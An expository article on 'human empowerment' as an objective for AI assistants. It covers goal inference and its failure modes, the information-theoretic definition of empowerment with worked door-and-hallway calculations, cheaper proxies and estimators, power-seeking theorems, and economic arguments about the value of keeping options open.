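# Human empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, and whether it respects autonomy

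## Helping a person whose goals are unknown

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI assistants. An assistant with this objective acts to increase how much a person's own actions can affect what happens next, and leaves her to decide how to use that influence. It does not try to infer what she wants and bring it about. The idea comes from research on artificial life and robotics in the 2000s. Assistants often have to act before anyone has told them the goal, and defenders of empowerment offer it as a way to handle this problem.

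*AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her, or it could move the objects and let her walk. Du and colleagues think either may be appropriate, depending on the context, and they concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between assisting people with a task and doing it for them. Suppose we extend the example so that the hallway has several doors, each behind its own pile. A robot that clears only one route is guessing which door she wants. Clearing several routes takes longer but avoids betting on a single destination.

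Researchers describe such cases using the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical score. An agent is anything that makes choices, here both the robot and the person. A state is a description of the whole situation at one moment, including where the person, the robot and the objects are. An action is a move an agent can make, such as pushing a box one step to the left. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action. A reward is the number an agent receives after each step, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Designers normally write the reward themselves, but the right reward for an assistant depends on what the person wants, which the designer does not know.

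### Inferring the goal

The usual response is to estimate the goal from behaviour, which is called goal inference. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for the reward that a person's behaviour would maximize. Since nobody behaves perfectly, most methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they take better actions more often than worse ones. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether a person wants the left door or the right door, and its model assumes that she steps towards the door she wants four times out of five. One step to the left moves the odds to four to one in favour of the left door, and a second moves them to sixteen to one. Once the odds are high enough, the assistant clears the left door.

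*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simple version of inverse reinforcement learning. First, the robot adopts the person's goal as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of getting her what she wants. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if she were alone, making coffee efficiently while the robot watches in silence. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are, and if it asked what the buttons do.

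Their solution, now generally called an assistance game, has two players, the person and the robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values. At each step, both see the current state and act, and each sees what the other did. Because they share the reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, even though the objective mentions neither.

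In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she maximizes the value of her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that reads this as ordinary efficient behaviour learns only that she prefers paperclips. If every strength of preference was equally likely beforehand, its best choice is 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. Making one of each would lose her 0.04, but a robot that took this as a sign of near-indifference would make 50 of each, worth 50, so she does better by acting less efficiently and more informatively. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that, in the best joint plan, the robot can choose its actions from the current state and its probabilities over the person's possible rewards, with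 no other record of the past.

### Two ways inference fails

All of this depends on a model of how people act, and the model may be wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid who can look only a few steps ahead. She goes to a nearby reward because she does not see a farther one, and a robot that assumes she is nearly rational concludes that the far reward cannot be much better. The robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. A shopper who picks one packet of peanuts reveals little about her tastes unless the observer knows which other packets she could have taken. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) constructs an extreme case in which the robot's beliefs move strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

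*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead a robot to badly wrong conclusions about what she wants. When actions are continuous, then for any set of observations there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the robot's model but whose real reward is far from the one the robot infers. This person is contrived, because her behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. The paper also proves that under a smoothness assumption (roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further never makes her more likely to), the expected error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks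 the assumption, but they also found that many natural biases satisfy it. These results give more reason to improve a wrong model of behaviour than to give up on inference.

A goal missing from the robot's list of candidates is harder to deal with. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has no term for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table. Her push happens to change that distance, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help here, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with each other and does not check whether any of them is right.

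Bobu and colleagues also proposed a remedy, in which the robot checks whether the push was an efficient way to get the change it registered. Someone who wanted the arm nearer the table would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests that she meant something else, and the robot then learns little or nothing from it. In recorded pushes from 12 people, the efficiency score was significantly higher for corrections the robot could represent than for those it could not. The check keeps the robot from learning the wrong goal but doesn't identify the right one, so the robot must still choose how to act after finding that none of its candidate goals fits.

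*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more radical objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If so, the single "true" reward function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Even if Berlin is wrong, there is still the practical problem that a person in a hallway may not have decided where she is going.

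### Leaving the choice to her

The alternative is to expand the range of outcomes the person can bring about and leave the choice to her. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The person is heading for C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal wrongly settles on B. A robot that raises her empowerment opens both B and C. Empowerment is roughly a count of the distinguishable outcomes her actions could produce, so the robot has no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

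The robot no longer needs a list of goals, but it still needs to know a good deal about her. It has to know that A is too small and where D leads. According to Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, the robot must pick out the human in its surroundings and know what she can do, how she perceives the world and what would follow from her actions. Errors about any of these can mislead an assistant that tries to empower her, much as errors about her habits can mislead one that tries to infer her goals.

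### The proposal from 2005 to 2020

The measure was originally meant for an agent to increase its own empowerment, not to help anyone else. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a general-purpose objective that a designer would not have to rewrite for every new task. They noticed that animals compete for dominance, people and states for money and power, and Othello players for mobility, the number of moves open to them. They argued that all of these make it possible to do many different things later if one wants to. Their advice to an agent with no more specific goal was to "keep your options open". They calculated where in small grid worlds and mazes an agent would be most empowered.

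Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used empowerment to make a non-player character (NPC), which the computer controls, help the player of a simple dungeon game. This companion fought beside the player but had no model of her goals. It looked two moves ahead and chose the action with the highest weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own (0.2) and its influence on what the player would perceive (0.3). When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy, because a dead player can't affect anything. It also tended to keep out of her way, and it followed her through narrow corridors that it would have avoided if it had considered only its own empowerment.

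At first the companion sometimes fled from the player because it treated every action open to her as equally likely, including shooting it. To fix this, the researchers added a "trust" rule that removed such actions from its predictions. Their evidence was qualitative. They watched the companion in a handful of scenarios and did not test whether people enjoyed playing with it. A sequel, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), created enemies that lower the player's empowerment instead of raising it. It also argued that the original method should produce sensible behaviour in games where progress towards a goal brings more options and influence. According to the paper, this is true of most games, but it may not be true of most of life.

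Salge and Polani had meanwhile applied the idea to robots in general. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots cannot reliably interpret a word like "harm", which even lawyers argue about, so Salge and Polani replaced each law with a quantity. They replaced the First Law with the human's empowerment and the Third with the robot's own. They replaced the Second with the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses, which is high when the robot stays within her reach and responds to her consistently. In one simulation, a laser that does not harm the robot blocks a person's way, and her empowerment is highest when the robot's body shields her from the beam. The robot's position makes this difference only when she is close enough to walk through the beam's path.

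Salge and Polani did not claim to offer a complete ethics for robots. They also noted that the robot's behavior depends on its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts consequences. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet but overlook the value of a restriction, such as an environmental law, that brings benefits only years later. A long horizon raises a different problem. In one of their thought experiments, a robot must either scratch one human or allow every robot on earth to be destroyed. Read strictly, the First Law forbids the scratch. Salge and Polani suggested that a robot maximizing human empowerment over a long enough period would inflict it, because the surviving robots would prevent many worse injuries. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but the robot would be doing a small wrong to one person, without asking her, for the sake of larger gains later.

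In 2020, Du and colleagues tested the method with human users. They added a term for the human's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward and had 20 people play a simulated lunar-landing game with a copilot trained on a rough approximation of that term. They recommend inferring the person's goal when the candidate goals are few and correct, and using empowerment when they are many or wrong. They also claim that the objective "preserves the person's autonomy", but they don't define autonomy. The closest they come is a set of survey questions on whether players felt in control of the lander and whether the copilot overrode them. They leave the different kinds of autonomy to philosophers and social scientists.

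### Autonomy, paternalism and manipulation

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own, but on most accounts autonomy is more than having many options. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for her own good without her consent, as when the robot locks the door to a steep staircase because she might fall. Manipulation is influencing what someone believes, wants or chooses by means that bypass or subvert her judgment, though exactly where it begins is disputed. The robot could manipulate her into taking the left door by playing on a fear it knows she has, without closing any of the other doors.

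In the original hallway these distinctions hardly matter. The person wants to get through, clearing the way lets her do so, and she picks the direction. But if she has asked the robot to leave the objects where they are because she wants that door blocked, clearing them would give her more options and override her decision. Salge and Polani have a partial reply. A robot that responds reliably to her requests also extends her influence over the world, so its calculation would give some weight to obeying her, though that weight might not be enough. This leaves open whether an assistant that maximizes her empowerment is respecting her autonomy or pursuing a different aim that often coincides with it.

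## How a person's empowerment is measured

Whether raising a person's empowerment respects her autonomy depends partly on what empowerment measures. Its definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver can learn about a message sent over an unreliable channel. Here the message is the person's actions, the channel is the world, and the receiver gets the state of the world some steps later. If someone could infer a lot about her actions from that later state alone, her actions made a large difference to it.

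Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, build the measure from three quantities. Entropy is the uncertainty about a result before anyone has seen it. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If S is the later state and p(s) is the probability of a particular state s, then

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, and a state that is certain has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty when an observer learns her action, A:

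I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

The last term is the observer's average uncertainty about the state after learning what she did. Subtracting it removes the variation due to chance and leaves the part that her action accounts for.

Mutual information depends on how often she takes each action. Someone who always stands still conveys nothing by standing still, even if every door is open. Empowerment avoids this by taking the largest mutual information that any way of acting could produce, which information theorists call the channel capacity:

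Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S),

where p(a) is the probability that she takes action a. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, treat the maximizing probabilities as a device for scoring her situation. They do not expect her to act that way.

### Doors and misfires

Du and colleagues drew their four doors without giving numbers, but we can calculate them. Suppose the person has five actions: she can stay in the hallway or try door A, B, C or D. If all four doors are shut, every action leaves her in the hallway, so her later state is certain and her empowerment is 0 bits.

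Now the robot opens B and C. She can end up in the hallway, behind B or behind C. Each action has only one possible result, so H(S|A) is 0 and the mutual information is the entropy of where she ends up. If she picked among her five actions at random, she would stay in the hallway three times out of five, because trying A or D leaves her there, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. The mutual information is highest when all three places are equally likely, at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In general, when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach.

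Opening A and D as well leaves her with the same three places to go, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C. Her empowerment is therefore still 1.58 bits.

Randomness in the results of a person's actions lowers her empowerment. Suppose she has two buttons, one for B and one for C, and each sends her through the wrong door one time in ten. If she presses them equally often, H(S) is 1 bit. Once an observer knows which button she pressed, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Her empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, which is only a little over half of what two reliable buttons would give. If each button misfired half the time, her empowerment would be 0, because her choice of button would have no influence on which door she went through. If the buttons always misfired, her empowerment would be 1 bit again, because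 she could get through either door by pressing the other button.

### What the designer has to choose

The formula leaves the designer to decide what counts as a state, which actions the person has and how far ahead to look. Each choice can change which situations score highest.

Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent in an open grid. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, so it can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits wherever it starts. They then added a box and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the box's position counted as part of the state.

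| | The box's position counts | Only the agent's position counts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can push the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| The box is fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |

An agent that maximized this number would approach the box, avoid it or ignore it, depending on the setup. In the top row, the agent has the same powers in both columns, and the only difference is whether the designer counts the agent's effects on the box.

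Klyubin and colleagues counted only what reaches the agent's own sensors, so an effect the agent cannot perceive adds nothing to its empowerment. Du and colleagues counted later states of the world, whether or not the person can perceive them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) counts the parts of the state that an agent is supposed to control, which it selects with a matrix it calls a sensor.

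Including everything in the state can favor control over things a person doesn't care about. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can give a person control over either seven on-off switches that have nothing to do with her goals, or which of four possible goals comes about. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so in three steps she can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, which gives a score of 9 bits. With the goals, she can reach any one of the four at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 histories and a score of 3.70 bits. Counting only the final state lowers the scores to 6 bits and 2.32 bits, but the switches still score higher. The designer could reverse the ranking by leaving the switches out of the state, but that requires a judgment about what might matter to her. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026)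 makes this judgment part of the measure by scoring a person's ability to bring about conditions she might want.

A person's measured empowerment also depends on which actions the designer lists. Suppose the robot would open any door if she asked. A shut door is no obstacle to her if the list includes asking and the horizon leaves time for the request, but it counts as a wall if the list includes only physical movements.

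Changing the horizon can also reverse a ranking. Suppose door B opens onto a place with three alcoves, each one step away, and door C opens onto a place with a corridor one step away, which leads in one more step to ten rooms. With a horizon of one step, the place behind B scores 2 bits (three alcoves, or staying put) and the place behind C scores 1 bit. With a horizon of two steps, the place behind B still scores 2 bits, but the place behind C scores log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits.

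A very long horizon can erase the differences in score between situations. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze of 100 cells, scores range from 1 to 2.32 bits at one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits at ten. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with 100 steps could reach any cell from any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. An assistant using such a horizon would gain nothing by clearing a hallway if the person could eventually get around the obstacles herself.

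The calculation also needs an assumption about what the assistant will do. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide which one of doors B and C to open. If the person has to commit to an action before she sees which door is open, her attempt to go through a door fails half the time, and her empowerment is 0.58 bits. If she can look first, she can always choose between staying and going through the open door, so her empowerment is 1 bit. Researchers call the first measure "open-loop" and the second "closed-loop". Du and colleagues used the open-loop definition. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios and the closed-loop version to be much harder to compute. For a person living with an unpredictable robot, the difference could be large, because people usually look before they try a door.

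### Potential influence and actual influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the maximization. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states when she and the assistant behave as they actually do. At each moment, the method picks a future step at random, with nearer steps more likely, and measures how much her current action reveals about the state at that step. It then sums these amounts over time, giving later ones less weight.

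Effective empowerment can be far below empowerment. With B and C open, a person who always goes to C has an empowerment of 1.58 bits but an effective empowerment of 0, because anyone who knows her habits can predict what she will do and what will result. If she split her visits evenly and randomly between B and C, her effective empowerment would be 1 bit. It can never exceed her empowerment, which is the maximum over all the ways she could act, including the way she actually does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for the closed-loop case. They also show that a person who pursues a known goal without any randomness has an effective empowerment of 0 even if she gets exactly what she wants, so a low score does not mean that she lacks control.

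Effective empowerment is still useful because an assistant can estimate it by watching what people do, whereas estimating the maximum requires knowing what would happen if they did things they never do. It also focuses on the kinds of states people tend to bring about. However, the score depends partly on the person's own behaviour, which an assistant may be able to change.

Papers often use one name for both quantities. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use "empowerment" to mean effective empowerment, and they attribute that quantity to Du and colleagues. But Du and colleagues defined empowerment as the maximum, and in their experiments they trained assistants on substitutes that are easier to compute. A result about one of these quantities may not hold for the others.

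### Calculating and estimating it

When actions have uncertain results, the standard way to find the action probabilities that maximize mutual information is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with every action equally likely and scores each one by how much its results differ from the average results. It then raises the probability of high-scoring actions, lowers that of the others, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle.

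Suppose the person can stay in the hallway or try one door that sticks half the time. If she chooses each with equal probability, she ends up in the hallway three times out of four. Staying scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits, and trying the door scores 0.21 bits. The average, 0.31 bits, is the mutual information for these probabilities. The first update raises the probability of staying from 50% to about 54%, and after further rounds it settles at 60%. Both actions then score 0.32 bits, which is her empowerment.

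This equality holds only at the maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats it as a general rule, equating mutual information with the highest score of any action. For other ways of acting, mutual information is the average of the scores. In the first round of this example, the average is 0.31 bits and the highest score is 0.42 bits. The mistake affects the paper's geometric explanation of effective empowerment but not the definition.

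Blahut–Arimoto works well for small problems, but five actions and a horizon of ten steps already give almost ten million action sequences to score. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the method as too computationally demanding for a robot that has to decide in real time, particularly when positions vary continuously and the program must estimate each score by sampling. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from them.

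Counting end states takes less computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) introduced a method that samples possible action sequences and estimates empowerment from the different end states they produce. Du and colleagues used a similar method in a small grid where a person was trapped behind blocks. They simulated 1,000 sequences and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks. This works if the person's actions have predictable results and the sample is large enough to catch most of the reachable states. The estimate can be badly wrong when the results depend on chance. If the robot opens B or C on a coin toss, enough samples will include the hallway, the place behind B and the place behind C. The count gives 1.58 bits, the same as if the robot had opened both doors, but a person who has to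 commit to her actions in advance has only 0.58 bits.

Another approach trains a model to guess her action from the state that followed. If q(A|S) is the probability that the model gives to the action she really took, then

I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + the average of log₂ q(A|S).

This is a variational lower bound, so it can underestimate the mutual information but never overestimate it, and a better model brings the estimate closer to the true value. For the two buttons that misfire one time in ten, a model that is 90% confident in the matching button gives the correct value of 0.53 bits. An overconfident model that assigns 99% gives only 0.32, because its rare mistakes lower the estimate so much. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of acting achieves, so the designer must also search for that way of acting. Du and colleagues considered existing versions of this method too slow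 for training an assistant alongside people.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a contrastive method, which trains a model to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. One part of the model learns to match a situation and the person's action with the states that followed. Another part does the same without seeing her action. The difference between their scores estimates how much her action changed the chance of a given later state. If stepping right doubles the chance that she ends up behind C, the difference is 1 bit in the cases where she does. Averaging these differences over recorded behaviour gives effective empowerment, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which assistant scores best. The method works with large, complicated states such as the layout of a kitchen, but the assistant has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a simulation.

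The quantity Yang and colleagues estimate differs from both main definitions. They define effective empowerment using the agents' actual behaviour and whole sequences of actions, but their published estimator varies only an agent's first action and gives every action the same probability. It then has everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon and records only the agent's own position. Equal probabilities can raise the score even when a change gives a person nothing new. With B and C open, choosing among her five actions with equal probability scores 1.37 bits. Opening the redundant door D raises this to 1.52 bits because she ends up behind C more often, while her true empowerment stays at 1.58 bits. An assistant that maximized the random-action score would therefore have a small incentive to open D.

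### When variance stands in for influence

If positions vary continuously, counting end states doesn't work, because almost every simulated path ends somewhere slightly different. Without noise, capacity would be infinite, because she could in principle encode unlimited information in the decimals of her position. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* deals with this by assuming a small amount of sensor noise and treating the relation between actions and results as linear. The water-filling algorithm then finds the capacity by putting most of the variation in her actions where their effects are easiest to distinguish from the noise.

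Du and colleagues needed something faster for their lunar-landing game. From each state they simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured the variance of the lander's final positions, meaning how widely they were spread. This takes very little computation, but it combines two things that empowerment separates. Suppose the player's choices contribute a variance P to the final position and random disturbances contribute N. If both follow bell curves, the mutual information is

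½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits,

while the variance proxy is P + N. Noise lowers the first and raises the second.

In calm air, let P be 9 and N be 1. The proxy is 10 and the mutual information is 1.66 bits. In a storm that leaves the player little control, let P be 1 and N be 24. The proxy rises to 25 and the mutual information falls to 0.03 bits, so an assistant that maximized the proxy would steer towards the storm. If the controls stopped working and the wind supplied a variance of 25, the proxy would still be 25 and the mutual information would be 0.

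This is why Du and colleagues assume that noise is low and the same in every state. If N never changes, a state with a higher P scores higher on both measures, so both rank states in the same order. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is unreliable when noise differs between states, and leave a rigorous study of it to later work. They compared the proxy with the known empowerment of a simulated pendulum and found that both peak when the pendulum is upright. This is encouraging for smooth physical systems with little noise, but it doesn't test the proxy when noise differs between states, which is where it should fail.

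Even without noise, variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while capacity depends on how many of them an observer can tell apart. A person who can choose between two places ten metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment, and a person who can choose among ten places in a row, half a metre apart, has 3.32 bits. If each person picks her places equally often, the variance is 25 square metres for the first and about 2 square metres for the second. Du and colleagues' experiment with human players used the variance proxy, so it directly tested an assistant that widens the spread of places the lander can reach, and it is only indirect evidence about one that maximizes empowerment.

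## Whether a wider range of options serves whatever a person wants

An assistant could measure a person's empowerment perfectly and still fail to help her if the options it opened were of no use to her. We might expect them to be useful, though, because some things serve many different goals. Whether she wants to write a novel, run a shop or raise a family, she will usually do better with good health, some savings, knowledge and the freedom to move around. An assistant that secured these for her could help without knowing her goal.

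### Means that serve many ends

Researchers who worry about powerful AI often argue that gaining power would help a machine achieve almost any goal. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that power would likewise serve almost any human goal, so an AI that sought power for people could be safe without a detailed model of human values. It would seek for people what a selfish machine would seek for itself, such as knowledge, wealth, health and social influence. Cannell adds that nearly every technical objection to a machine that empowers humans also applies to one that empowers itself, so anyone who thinks a selfish machine is feasible should accept that a machine that empowers humans is feasible too.

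One worry is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes it hard. Cannell replied that empowerment is unusually resistant to this. He argued that, over a long enough horizon, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals begin the same way, by gathering resources and learning how the world works, and that empowerment tracks this shared beginning directly. For short-term goals, which this argument doesn't cover, he suggested that the machine learn what people value.

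The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected, in a comment on Cannell's essay, that the values furthest from empowerment determine what people ultimately do with their resources. Two people may both save for twenty years, one to found a hospital and the other to build a yacht. An assistant that knows only that they are saving can help both of them for most of that time, but it doesn't know what the money is for. Byrnes also doubted that a machine would learn a reliable concept of empowerment from everyday examples. He wrote that he had a concept of empowerment himself but had no idea how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

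Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals, from the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue power. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for an empowering assistant needs only the first claim, so it is easier to defend than the argument that AI systems will seize power. But an assistant that robbed the bank for him would increase his empowerment by doing something he rejects.

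### A theorem about keeping options open

Suppose a person must go through one of two one-way doors. The left door leads to one place where she can stay, and the right door leads to two. If we assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these places in every possible order, the best place is behind the right door in four of the six cases. Whenever the left place is best, swapping its value with that of the same place on the right each time gives a different case in which the right door is better. The right door is therefore better in at least as many cases as the left.

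Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this. Suppose that the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after a second, and that the agent can't reach either set of futures in any other way. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. This holds whether the agent cares mostly about the near or the distant future. The copy must also match in timing, so a state that takes an extra step to reach doesn't count as a copy of a nearer one. Turner and colleagues also proved a theorem for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, in which such delays don't matter and the comparison is between the states, or cycles of states, where an agent could settle.

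They also defined a measure of power, written POWER, which is roughly the best result an agent could get from a state, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

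If each place has a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a person can go straight to any of n places and stay there, her POWER is n/(n + 1). One place gives 0.5, two give 0.67 and ten give 0.91. Empowerment also rises with n, but it grows without limit while POWER levels off, so the two measures can rank risky choices differently. If an assistant can either leave her with ten places for certain or toss a coin between one place and a thousand, the coin toss has higher average empowerment (4.98 bits against 3.32) but lower average POWER (0.75 against 0.91). Once she has ten places, another 990 are unlikely to include one that is much better for her, while having only one could leave her much worse off.

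Turner and colleagues give another case where the measures disagree, adapted here to an evening out. In one town, a person's choice of restaurant determines which of two cinemas she can reach afterwards. In the other, she can combine either restaurant with either cinema. In both towns she can reach two places at dinner time and two at film time, so counting end states gives the towns the same score at either horizon. POWER is higher in the second town because she can have her favourite restaurant and her favourite film on the same evening. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted to handle this, perhaps by measuring her influence over whole sequences of states.

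However, more POWER isn't always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where one route leads to three destinations and another leads more quickly to only two of them. When every destination is equally likely to be the best, the three-destination route has more POWER (0.75 against 0.67), but the quicker route is optimal two times out of three. An assistant that always chose the slower route to keep all three destinations available would therefore delay two people in three.

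The theorem also assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of its options. In principle, a person can choose the winning lottery ticket, but she doesn't know which one it is. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on what an agent would actually do with each goal. In their example, an agent can end up in five places, with random values as before. An agent that wanders at random gets 0.5 on average, one that knows the way to three of the places gets 0.75, and one that knows the way to all five gets 0.83. Someone who doesn't know how to reach the options she already has may therefore gain more from learning how than from being given another option. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to policies that a system has learned.

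### Most rearrangements are not most people

The theorem compares numbers of rearrangements, and turning those into a probability that a real person has a particular goal would take a further argument. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be likelier than others. Thorstad shows how much this matters with the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning those four values to the four acts, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of pedestrians are likely to be criminals.

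Thorstad also imagines a "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it can move from any state to any other. The states differ only in some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most rearrangements of the rewards. Thorstad uses the example to argue against the prediction that AI systems will resist being switched off, but it applies equally to an assistant that counts options. Such an assistant could score very highly by giving a person a thousand shades of wallpaper. A designer could leave the shades out of the count only by judging what matters to that person, as with the seven irrelevant switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example.

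### A theorem about reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem about assistance itself, which it presents as the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. Let E be the person's effective empowerment, and let J be the reward she gets, averaged over the goals she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A third number, β, describes how reliably she chooses better actions, with 0 meaning that she acts at random. The theorem is that

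√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is about 2.718. If β is also 2.718, an effective empowerment of 0.25 would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.5. (E is in natural-logarithm units here, each worth about 1.44 bits.)

The theorem assumes that every way of dividing value among the states is equally likely to be the person's goal, that she is noisily rational (she chooses each action with a probability based on its value to her), that every state is reachable, and that the horizon is very long. Even if all four assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a lower limit on her average reward. Raising E from 0.04 to 0.09 would raise that limit from 0.2 to 0.3, while her actual average reward could fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

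There is also a simple case in which the inequality is false. Suppose a person with a β of 1 chooses between two one-way doors and stays wherever she ends up. Since J is at most 1, the theorem implies that her effective empowerment is at most 1/e², or about 0.2 bits. But someone this unreliable takes the better door at most 73% of the time, and her choice determines where she stays, so her effective empowerment is at least 0.84 bits.

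The proof rules out such cases by assuming that, given her goal, the distant future is independent of any single action. That is reasonable if she can always go back and choose again, but then her effective empowerment shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, and so does the reward the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that more effective empowerment will bring her more of what she wants. The paper's experiments are separate evidence.

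The assumption about goals would matter even if the proof were sound. According to the paper's appendix, if some goals are more likely than others, the objective needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. An assistant would need to know something about people's goals to calculate that correction.

### When she doesn't yet know what she will want

Economists have a different reason to value options, which is that people are often unsure of their own future tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how someone might rank sets of options, knowing that she will pick one item from the set later. If she already knew her later taste, two sets combined would be exactly as good as the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combination to be better than either, while requiring that a set never be worse than any part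 of it. In the form given by the economist Philipp Sadowski, Kreps's formula for the value of a set A is

V(A) = Σ π(s) × max over x in A of uₛ(x),

where π(s) is the weight on a possible future taste s, and uₛ(x) is how much she would value option x if she had that taste.

Suppose a person is buying a ticket for tomorrow. There is a 60% chance that she will be in the mood for the park, in which case the park will be worth 10 to her and the museum 4. Otherwise the park will be worth 2 and the museum 8. A ticket for the park alone is worth 6.8 on average and one for the museum alone is worth 5.6, but a ticket that lets her decide in the morning is worth 9.2. Adding a shopping centre that she would never prefer to both of the others leaves the value at 9.2. In Kreps's formula, an extra option never lowers the value of a set, and it raises the value only if she might want that option more than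 everything else in the set.

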